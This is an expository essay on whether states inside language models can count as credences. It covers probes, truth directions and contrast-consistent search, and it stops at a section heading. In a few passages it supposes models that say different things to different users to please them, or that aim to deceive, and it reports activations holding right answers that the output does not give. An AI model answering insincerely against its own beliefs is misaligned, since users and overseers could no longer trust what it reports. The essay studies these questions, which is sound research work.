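# Internal representations as candidate credences in language models

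## What a credence is and what a language model contains

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which is the true or false claim that a declarative sentence expresses. Philosophers usually write a credence as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and both they and economists use credences to explain how people choose under uncertainty. Researchers who test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now attribute credences to those models too. Some of them look for the credence inside the model, in the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. Whether anything inside a model could be a degree of belief, particularly one about right and wrong, depends on what a credence is and what a language model contains.

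### Credence, belief, desire and talk

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today. Suppose a woman has that credence as she leaves home. She rates the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at 1 and the misery of getting soaked at 5. Leaving the umbrella behind has an expected disutility of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, which is more than 1, so she takes it. With a credence of 0.1, it would be 0.5, and she would leave the umbrella at home.

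A person may carry an umbrella even though she does not believe that it will rain. If we describe people only in terms of all-or-nothing belief, we group her with someone whose credence in rain is 0.01 and who leaves the umbrella at home.

A credence is different from a desire. A gardener who longs for rain can have the same credence of 0.25 as the woman. Utility is the numerical counterpart of desire, and it can change while the credence stays the same. If the woman were wearing old clothes and rated a soaking at only 3, she would leave her umbrella at home, though she thought rain no less likely. A credence is also different from the number a person states. The woman may tell her son that the chance of rain is fifty-fifty to get him into a coat, even though her credence is 0.25, and a recorded announcement can play the words "25 percent" although the recording has no degree of belief.

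### A state inside, or a summary of choices

Theorists disagree about what kind of thing the 0.25 is. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes a mentalist reading from a behaviourist one. For mentalists, a credence is a psychologically real state that, together with utilities, causes behaviour. On this reading, the 0.25 is something in the woman and part of why she reaches for the umbrella.

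For behaviourists a credence is a formal construct that a theorist derives from an agent's preferences. This reading is common in microeconomics and rests on a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's framework an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and the agent has preferences over acts. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms (one of them is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then there is exactly one credence function cr, and a utility function u that is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher value of

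Σ cr(s) × u(outcome of the act in s), summed over all states s.

The theorem guarantees numbers that fit the choices. It does not require that anything in the agent compute the sum.

A search inside a model could find credences only on the mentalist reading. On the behaviourist reading, two systems with the same preferences have the same credences, whatever goes on inside them. An internal pattern that tracked a system's choices would be a useful predictor of its credences, but it would not be the credences themselves, and failing to find such a pattern would not be evidence that the system lacked them.

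Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models intend the mentalist reading. These researchers cite the confidence a model reports, or how often it repeats an answer, as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would cite a record of consistent choices. They also hope to learn about the model's processing, which they could not do if credences were causally inert constructs. Keeling and Street conclude that it is plausible that models actually have credences in the mentalist sense, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

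Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief or a credence because of its functional role: what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. On this view, what the state is made of does not matter, so a computer could have credences just as a person does. One can accept functionalism about credences and still deny that a computer feels anything.

Representationalism is the view that believing something means having an internal representation with that content that plays the right role. A representationalist would say that something in the woman's head represents rain today, and that it is a credence rather than a wish because of how it influences her planning. The proposal that an instrument might detect a model's credence combines functionalism with representationalism.

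Dispositionalists instead hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason in certain ways. Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever we would attribute to it on the best overall interpretation. On either view, a model might have beliefs even if nobody could identify a separate internal state for each one.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention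 lets the model connect "it" with the class.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at one token and one layer. A 40-layer model therefore computes 480 activations for a 12-token sentence, each typically thousands of numbers long, and a researcher has to choose which to examine.

The model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine what each layer does to its input. During training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the error. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its responses. The weights normally stay fixed when people use the finished model, but the model computes new activations for each text.

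After the last layer the model assigns a score, called a logit, to each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits x₁, x₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

T is the temperature, which the user can set. To produce text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

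Researchers have treated these next-token probabilities as credences. On this view, if a model given the prompt "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" assigns a probability of 0.75 to the token "True", it has a credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed the film. But the probability also depends on the temperature, a setting that the user can change and that can hardly affect what the model believes. Suppose the logits are 2 for "True" and 0 for "False", with every other token negligible. The probability of "True" is then 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 2. Keeling and Street allow that privileging the temperature the developers used in training, typically 1, is a fair solution to this problem.

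Their other objection, that the probabilities attach to tokens while credences attach to propositions, is harder to meet. A model can affirm that Fincher directed the film with "Yes", "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of "Yes" alone is too low. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens still leaves some probability on irrelevant words such as "triangle". Dividing that total by the combined probability of the affirmative and negative tokens excludes the irrelevant words, but it also excludes "probably" and "perhaps", which express the kind of attitude the researcher wanted to measure. There is no obvious way to merge a probability of 0.70 for "Yes" and one of 0.12 for "probably" into a single number. The questions "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also yield different probabilities, though they concern the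 same proposition.

Asking the model for its confidence is also indirect. An answer such as "75%" is one draw from a distribution over possible replies, so another run may produce a different figure. Researchers can repeat the question a hundred times and count the answers, but Keeling and Street find no positive account of why those frequencies should reflect a credence. A model might also give well-calibrated figures, so that 80 percent of the claims it rates at 80 percent are true, merely by imitating how a well-calibrated person talks. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who train models to express uncertainty, raised this possibility about their own work.

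### Directions and probes

These difficulties are a reason to examine the model's activations, although doing so does not remove all of them. An activation also belongs to a particular token in a particular wording, so researchers still have to show that what they measure depends on the proposition rather than the phrasing.

We can picture an activation vector as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the text appears to vary. A truth direction is one along which activations for true statements tend to lie further than activations for false ones.

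A probe is a small classifier, separate from the language model, that researchers train on texts with known labels. It takes only the model's activations as input and predicts a property of the text. A common kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned coefficient, adds the products and a constant, and uses the logistic function to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. The coefficients define a direction in activation space. In two dimensions, with coefficients of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, an activation of (1.5, 0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts to about 0.82. This number has the form of a credence, but so far it is only the probe's estimate of a label.

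A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model does not use. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammar. If a probe can tell from an activation whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the activation carries that information. Testing whether the model relies on it requires an intervention, a change to the activation while the model runs. If erasing the information makes the model produce verbs that no longer agree with their subjects, the model was using it. A representation must meet further conditions to count as a belief, and Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four criteria for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

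Probes predict the truth of statements from activations better than chance. Keeling and Street accept this as a sign that models may have attitudes of some kind towards propositions, but point out that it doesn't show these attitudes are credences. A probe would succeed just as well if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, and even a belief-like state might lack the scale of degrees that a credence requires.

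Identifying the content of a state requires as much care as identifying the attitude. Chalmers points out that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system does not show whether the system represents *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. Even once the proposition is known, it could be a goal, a belief about what is happening, or a supposition made for the sake of argument. Chalmers prefers the term "generalized propositional attitudes" to avoid prejudging whether machines have minds. The class is broad enough to include a thermostat's representation of the temperature and its target.

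### Occurrent and dispositional attitudes

Chalmers calls an attitude dispositional if it is typically inactive but can be activated, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent attitude is active at a given time, as when someone looking at a medal table judges that France has won more medals than Australia. On Chalmers's account, the activations in a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes, and the weights would encode dispositional ones.

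Since a probe sees only activations, the most it can detect directly is an occurrent attitude, a judgement that the model makes while it processes a particular text. Between texts there are no activations to read. Researchers therefore have to infer any standing beliefs, like those a sleeping person has about Paris, from readings on many texts, and the inference is weaker when those readings disagree.

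### Credences about right and wrong

A person may be unsure whether eating fish is wrong because she doesn't know whether fish feel pain, which is a question of non-moral fact. Or she may be certain that they do but doubt whether it is wrong to cause animals pain for food. This second kind of doubt is moral uncertainty, in which credence is divided between moral claims or theories. It can affect what people do, as the chance of rain did. Someone with a credence of 0.25 that eating fish is gravely wrong may stop eating fish without believing that it is gravely wrong.

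Moral uncertainty has become a practical matter for language models because at least one leading developer has written that it wants its models to handle it well. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains its models with the help of a document it calls a constitution. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces how that document changed. The 2023 version was a set of short, precise rules on which response to prefer, drawn from sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its successor favours broad values and good judgement over rigid rules, and Anthropic's summary of it includes skill in handling moral uncertainty and disagreement in the central aim for Claude's ethics.

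The fullest statement is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility that empirical ones deserve, and to recognize that one can try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". (Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true.) Calibration is a demanding standard here because there is no agreed record of moral truths to check against, whereas a weather forecaster can count how often it rained after a forecast of 25 percent. Anthropic also leaves open whether a true, universal ethics exists.

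A model trained on such a document will probably hedge when a user asks about euthanasia or eating animals. The hedging is weak evidence of divided credence, because training could have produced the phrases without dividing the model's credence. Anthropic states in its introduction to *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that the behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

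*Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, an online essay about the uncertainty that Claude expresses about itself, proposes a test based on how the hedging came about. By this test, the uncertainty is a stance tied to the model's beliefs if the developers explained their reasons and let the model reach a different answer without penalty, and the model agreed with them. The test is sensible but limited, because the agreement would also consist of words the model produced, which need interpreting as much as the hedging did.

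Two models could answer a question about euthanasia with the same sentence, that thoughtful people disagree. One might give it as a fixed response to the topic, while the other's answer might depend on an internal state that shifts when the user makes a good argument and that also affects the advice the model gives to a doctor.

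## The role an internal state must play to count as a credence

Researchers looking for credences inside a language model need to know what a credence does. Philosophers described this role for people long before language models existed, and some have now turned the description into tests that researchers can apply to activations.

### Belief as a guide to action

The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the classic account in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He proposed that the degree of a belief is the extent to which the believer is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that a strong belief is one that comes with a strong feeling, because people feel hardly anything about what they take for granted.

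His example is a traveller at a crossroads who takes the road he thinks is probably right. Some way off across the fields he sees a person he could ask. The surer he is of the road, the shorter the detour he will make. Suppose that the right road is worth r to him and the wrong road w, and that walking a distance d to ask costs him f(d). If his degree of belief is p and he doesn't ask, he can expect pr + (1 − p)w. If he asks, he gets r − f(d). At the longest detour he would accept, the two amounts are equal, so

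p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w).

If r is 10, w is 0 and the longest acceptable detour has a disutility of 2, then p is 0.8. This calculation requires knowing what the traveller wants, because a traveller who hardly cares where he ends up will make only a short detour, however unsure he is.

Ramsey at first gave degrees of belief a psychological reading. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced it with a more abstract one, on which degrees of belief express a consistency condition on the theory that people maximize expected utility. A search through activations needs something like his earlier reading, which was closer to mentalism.

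In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) posed the more general problem of how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis allowed beliefs and desires to come in degrees. A solution is correct if it conforms, more or less, to common-sense principles about how beliefs and desires relate to evidence and behaviour. Under the Principle of Charity, Karl should turn out to believe roughly what we would believe if we had his evidence, including any mistakes we would have made. Under the Rationalization Principle, his beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each of his actions has the highest expected utility of those open to him, calculated from the degrees of belief and desire that the interpreter attributes to him.

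In the method Lewis favoured, the interpreter treats Karl's speech as more behaviour to explain, with no special authority, and decides what his sentences mean only after working out his attitudes. This order suits language models because their statements about their own confidence may be imitation.

Lewis did not intend a practical procedure, since nobody could know all the physical facts about Karl. Chalmers points out that the problem is closer to a practical one when Karl is replaced by an AI system, because researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of its structure, weights and activations. But Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not the only being of his kind. It is unclear what the corresponding kind would be for a language model. It could be every copy with the same weights, or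 every system trained on human text.

Lewis's principles don't specify how Karl's brain stores his beliefs. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of representationalism, did set requirements for the internal states that represent a system's beliefs. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) presents his view, these states must themselves affect what the system does, and their effects must follow the patterns of ordinary reasoning. For example, if someone represents that the shop closes at five and that it is now six, these states should lead her to represent that the shop is closed, and to stay at home.

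### Evidence, coherence and choice

On these accounts, a credence responds to evidence, fits with the person's other credences and combines with her preferences to produce action. Take the woman who has a credence of 0.25 in rain and who, in her old clothes, rates a soaking at 3 and the nuisance of an umbrella at 1. She is about to leave without it when she notices dark clouds. Suppose she thinks such clouds appear on 80 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry ones. Her new credence in rain should be

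(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) ≈ 0.57.

Her credence that it will stay dry should fall from 0.75 to 0.43, and her credence that it will rain and the bus will be late can't be higher than 0.57. The expected disutility of going without the umbrella rises from 0.75 to about 1.71, so she takes it.

Other states play only part of this role. A barometer's needle responds to evidence about rain, but the barometer makes no decisions that the needle could influence. The gardener's longing for rain influences what he does, but dark clouds give him no reason to long for it more.

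Researchers can measure a person's credence from outside. For example, they can ask her to announce a probability x for rain and promise to pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. She maximizes her expected payment by announcing her actual credence. If her credence is 0.25, she expects about 81 cents from announcing 0.25 but only 75 cents from announcing 0.5.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that methods relying on monetary payoffs fail for language models, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it if they could. They also considered the behaviour of models too limited to reveal stable beliefs. This second point is now somewhat weaker, because agents built on language models carry out long software projects and revise their plans when something fails. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend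 examining a model's internal states instead, since researchers can inspect and alter every activation and restart the model from the same state as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a candidate state read by a probe is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

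A state is accurate if its readings are mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to know the truth. If it comes in degrees, it should also do well on a scoring rule like the one above. We require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well. For example, a state that reads high for "Paris is the capital of France" and low for "Penguins can fly" is right about both sentences. A state fails the criterion if it reads high for both of them and for false sentences in general.

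Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy to reasonableness as a criterion because reasonableness is much harder to test and explains success less well. They grant that a model trained on misleading text could have reasonable but false beliefs. They compare their criterion to how we would start interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would first assume that she is right about whether it is raining, and leave her opinions on monetary policy until later.

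Researchers can test accuracy only on claims whose truth is settled, which excludes "Humans have free will" and most contested moral claims. On settled claims, truth also coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or being easy to verify online. A probe may have found one of these instead, and some early probes did stop working when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not".

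A state is coherent if its readings are logically consistent, in the case of all-or-nothing belief, or obey the rules of probability, in the case of degrees of belief. If the reading for "Paris is in France" is 0.9, the reading for "Paris is not in France" should be close to 0.1. The method should also produce readings for compound sentences. The reading for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should be no higher than the reading for either half. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, so a state with readings of 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other is incoherent.

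One reason for this criterion comes from the theory of rational belief. Another is that if the readings changed with the wording, we would not know which one to call the model's opinion. Requiring perfect coherence would be too strict, since people do not have it either.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, many things other than belief are also coherent, so coherence alone does not show that a state is a credence. The sentences that are true in the Sherlock Holmes stories form a fairly consistent set, so a state that tracked truth in the stories would give coherent readings, including a high reading for the false claim that Holmes lived in Baker Street.

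A state is uniform if the same representation, read in the same way, works for different subjects. A single direction that separates true from false statements about cities, plants and the sizes of numbers would be uniform. A direction that works for numbers but not for cities would not. Nor would one that points towards truth for cities and towards falsehood for plants, because a researcher would have to know the subject before interpreting the reading. The criterion is meant to let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions where they do not know the answer and so cannot train a probe. Uniformity is not sufficient alone, because a direction that tracked sentence length could also be uniform.

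Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of truth that we could use. Whether a model meets the requirement can also depend on our measuring methods. If researchers learned to predict that a model evaluates simple sentences in early layers and compound ones in later layers, a method that took this into account could be uniform even though the state's location varied. This makes uniformity a strange condition on having a credence, since a person's credences do not depend on the quality of brain scanners. It is more plausible as a condition on a good measuring method, in which case a failure of uniformity would show only that we lack such a method.

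The last criterion, use, is that the model tends to rely on the state as it would on a belief when it produces its output. This follows from the idea that beliefs guide action. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that is asked what to take out into the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. At first it chooses the umbrella. Suppose researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it chooses the newspaper because that gives at least some protection. The answer has changed as it would if the model had lost that belief but kept its other beliefs and its goal. If the same push didn't affect any of the model's answers, the state would not meet the criterion.

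Many states that influence a model's output are not beliefs, such as the representation of singular and plural that it uses to choose verb forms. It is also harder to say how editing a belief should change the output, because that requires some idea of the model's goals. A model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive both do better with true beliefs, but they produce opposite statements. Similarly, measuring the traveller's confidence required knowing how much he cared about his destination.

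The criteria are much stronger together than separately, since a direction that tracks sentence length fails on accuracy and one that tracks the Holmes stories fails outside fiction. A state that represented what most people believe might still meet all of them, because it would be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent and applicable to every subject. It would also help predict what people write, so a system trained to do that would probably use it. To distinguish this state from a belief, researchers would need to test claims that most people get wrong and the model has had the chance to get right.

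Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave responding to evidence off their list, although it is central to the role of a credence, because philosophers disagree more about how beliefs should change over time than about how they should fit together at one time. The omission matters for language models because the weights of a finished model normally never change, and the philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state one could not change in response to strong counterevidence is not a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn from the text they are given. After reading a few examples of a task, a model often does better on the next one, and Sang Michael Xie and colleagues found that one early model, GPT-2, improved with more examples much as an ideal statistician would. On this view, the activations could contain beliefs that change with evidence even though the weights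 do not.

### The possibility of being wrong

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for when a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them in the right way for its task, and they must be able to misrepresent the property.

Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy condition to Harding's information condition, and their use condition to Harding's use condition. They add coherence and uniformity conditions because a representation of truth, unlike one of grammatical number, has to cover every subject and every combination of sentences. They consider Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant because any state that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly.

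When a probe's reading doesn't match the facts, it is difficult to tell whether the model has a false belief or the probe has misread it. Suppose a probe reads "true" for the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Researchers who score the probe against the facts will count an error in either case. To distinguish the two, they would have to check whether the model acts as if Sydney were the capital, for instance by sending a user there to visit the national parliament. Without such checks, a probe's accuracy could measure how often the model is right, how well the probe reads it, or some mixture of the two.

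### From representation to belief

A state must represent something to be a belief, and philosophers disagree about what representation requires. Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against the main theories. They rely heavily on Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time.

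Informational theories hold that a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On these theories, the success of probes in recovering the board from Othello-GPT's activations is strong evidence that the model represents the board. But the activations might contain only a record of the moves, from which a probe that had learned the rules could compute the board. Fodor's condition that representations must have effects of their own addresses this worry. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to change the colour of a square, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board.

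Fodor also required the effects to resemble ordinary reasoning. The evidence on this is mixed. Othello-GPT can predict moves on boards it has never seen, including boards that no legal game could produce, but other researchers have found that it relies partly on many separate, narrow rules.

Structural theories require the relations among internal states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that in models trained only on text, the representations of colour words are arranged somewhat as people arrange colours by similarity.

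On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on why the state exists. Toads, for example, have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and it represents such objects because responding to them helped earlier toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects weights in a comparable way, by keeping those that reduce prediction errors. Mutations are random, while training changes weights in a calculated direction, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this difference should matter to the theory.

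They conclude that language models represent the world, but that it remains open whether models have beliefs and desires. Othello-GPT illustrates the difference between representing something and believing it. It uses its representation of the board only to predict legal moves. A player who believes that a square is black can use that belief to win, to lose on purpose to a child or to describe the position to a friend.

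Chatbots and agents have a much wider range of behaviour, but Goldstein and Levinstein regard its instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the claim that they have beliefs. A slight change in a question can lead to a very different answer, and a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another hardly has the role of a belief. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, but says different things to different people because it isn't always sincere. Unlike the first reply, the second implies that the internal state should stay the same while the answers vary.

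### A proposition and a number

Keeling and Street think it is too quick to infer that a model has credences from what it can do, without identifying a particular internal state. For example, a model can move through a simulated building by typing commands such as "move left" and afterwards describe the layout. One could argue that the best explanation is that it has degrees of confidence about where things are. They compare this to a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, that the success of physics would be a miracle if the particles it describes did not exist. But statistical patterns in language might be enough to produce the same descriptions.

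Probes that perform better than chance strengthen the case that an internal state is a credence, but Keeling and Street worry that the state could instead be a desire that happens to correlate with truth. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing sentences such as "The earthquake killed thousands of people". If the sentence is true, the model's credence in it should be high and its desire for it should be low. Researchers could also change the model's goal. Its credence about where the exit is should stay the same whether it wants to leave the building or stay inside.

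Keeling and Street also require a credence to pair a proposition with a number that corresponds to a degree of confidence. Lewis likewise describes Karl as believing a proposition to a certain degree at a certain time. A state that only marked sentences as true or false could be accurate, coherent, uniform and used without being a credence. It could not explain why the woman takes an umbrella when she doesn't believe it will rain. A state can explain such behavior in a model only if it has intermediate values and the model weighs them against what is at stake. A reading of 0.25 should make the model cautious when a mistake would be serious, but not when it would be trivial.

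An internal state does not count as a credence just because it has a numerical value, since familiarity and importance also come in degrees. Chalmers imagines a complete record of an AI system's attitudes. For a chess program, it would list both the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. He notes that it is not obvious how to extend probing from belief-like states to probabilities and goals, since researchers have no independent record of these to train a probe on.

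An experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues comes closest to meeting this demand. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on sequences produced by an artificial process that moved at random between hidden states. An ideal observer who saw only the sequence could calculate how likely each hidden state was at every step. Shai and colleagues found that the networks' activations encoded these probabilities in an orderly geometric arrangement. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the encoded probabilities as, in effect, the network's credences about the hidden state. That description is reasonable for the numbers themselves, since each is attached to a definite possibility and changes with the evidence. But the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities because they had designed the process, and nobody can calculate them for most claims in ordinary language.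 The networks also had no choices to make in which they could weigh a probability against a preference.

To establish that a state in a language model is a credence, researchers would therefore have to show that:

- its readings are correct where the model should know the answer, and depend on the proposition rather than the wording or the subject;
- it comes in degrees that behave like probabilities and measure confidence rather than familiarity, popularity or desire;
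- the model relies on it in what it says and does, in ways that also depend on its goals;
- it changes when the model receives evidence, and stays the same when only the phrasing or the persona changes;
- for moral claims, there is some way to recognize it without an agreed list of right answers.

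## How truth directions are found and how far they generalize

Most experiments so far address the first of these requirements, that a state's readings are correct and depend on the proposition rather than its wording or topic. Researchers collect sentences known to be true or false, run a language model on them, and look for a direction in its activations that separates the true ones from the false ones. They then test that direction on sentences of a different kind.

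### Probes trained on labelled sentences

Researchers first have to choose which token and layer to take the activation from. Attention passes information only forwards, so the activation at "The" in "The earth is round" cannot depend on the rest of the sentence. Most researchers therefore use the last word or the full stop. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose the layer where the distance between the true and false groups was largest relative to the spread within each group.

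Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose which activations to use by testing which ones affected the model's answer. They ran Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on a text that ended by asking whether "The city of Toronto is in Canada" is true, and saved its activations. They then ran it on the same text with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", swapped in the saved activations one at a time, and recorded which swaps made the answer "TRUE" more likely. The activations that had this effect were at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the whole text, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark used those at the end of the statement, which probably summarize it.

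The commonest probe is logistic. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the output for an activation h is

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here μ is the average activation in the training set and w is a list of coefficients, one for each number in h. Training adjusts w to reduce a penalty, and the final w is the truth direction. The penalty is −log p for a true sentence and −log(1 − p) for a false one. For a true sentence, an output of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, and an output of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30.

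Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler method that involves no optimization. They averaged the activations of the true sentences, did the same for the false ones, and subtracted:

θ = μ_true − μ_false.

The probe's output is σ(θ · x), where x is the activation minus the overall average.

Taking the difference of means and training a logistic classifier can give different directions for the same data. Suppose that truth adds (1, 0) to an activation, falsehood adds (−1, 0), and the topic of the sentence adds (s, s), with s anywhere between −3 and 3. The mean difference is (2, 0), which is exactly the shift from false to true, but it misclassifies a true sentence with s = −3, whose activation is (−2, −3). Logistic training gives a multiple of (1, −1), which cancels out the topic and classifies every sentence correctly, although changing a sentence from false to true does not shift its activation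 in that direction.

Marks and Tegmark adjusted the mean-difference probe for variation within the groups of true and false sentences by using σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where θ is the mean difference, x is the activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own group's average. They made this adjustment only when testing on sentences of the same kind as the training set. In the larger models, the plain mean difference classified new kinds of sentences about as well as logistic probes, and adding it to the activations usually changed the model's answers more.

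### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each of a model's activations has only two numbers, and four sentences produce the activations below. The scores are each activation's dot products with two mean-difference directions. A positive score means "true".

| Sentence | Activation | Score on (2, 4) | Score on (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
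| Paris is not in Spain (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

A probe trained on the two affirmative sentences has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It classifies both correctly but gets both negations wrong. If we train on all four sentences, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the direction is (2, 0) and the probe classifies all four correctly.

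The second number in each activation is 2 when the sentence mentions France and −2 when it mentions Spain, with or without "not". It might represent how closely the model associates Paris with the country. Among affirmative sentences, association predicts the label as well as truth does and affects the activations more, so a probe trained on those sentences relies mostly on association.

### Contrast-consistent search

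Training a probe on labels requires questions that people can already answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

They turn each question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ is the question with the answer "No". The activations for x⁺ and x⁻ differ in two ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the difference in wording, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A logistic probe then gives each text a number p between 0 and 1, and training reduces the sum of two losses,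 averaged over all pairs:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the probe's two outputs, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), add up to 1. The confidence loss is needed because a probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Because training rewards extreme outputs regardless of the model's own confidence, these outputs are poor candidates for credences. After training, the probe's probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

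In the two-dimensional example, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" form a contrast pair, and so do the two sentences about Spain. The second number is the same for both members of a pair, so a probe that used it could not make the two outputs add up to 1 in both pairs. The search therefore finds the horizontal direction without any labels. It cannot determine which end of that direction represents truth, because swapping the ends leaves both losses unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so the lowest possible accuracy is 50 percent.

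*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* reports tests of its method on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and short-story endings. One model had trained on most of these datasets. Across the other five, the method, which uses no labels, averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 percent after adjusting for any general preference for one answer. A logistic probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent.

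Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA's activations was 82.1 percent without the wrong answers and 83.8 percent with them. This suggested that a model's activations could represent the right answer while its output followed bad examples. But only one of the six models, GPT-J, was of the type now used in chatbots, and the probe's accuracy on that model was about 62 percent.

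### What happened when researchers added "not"

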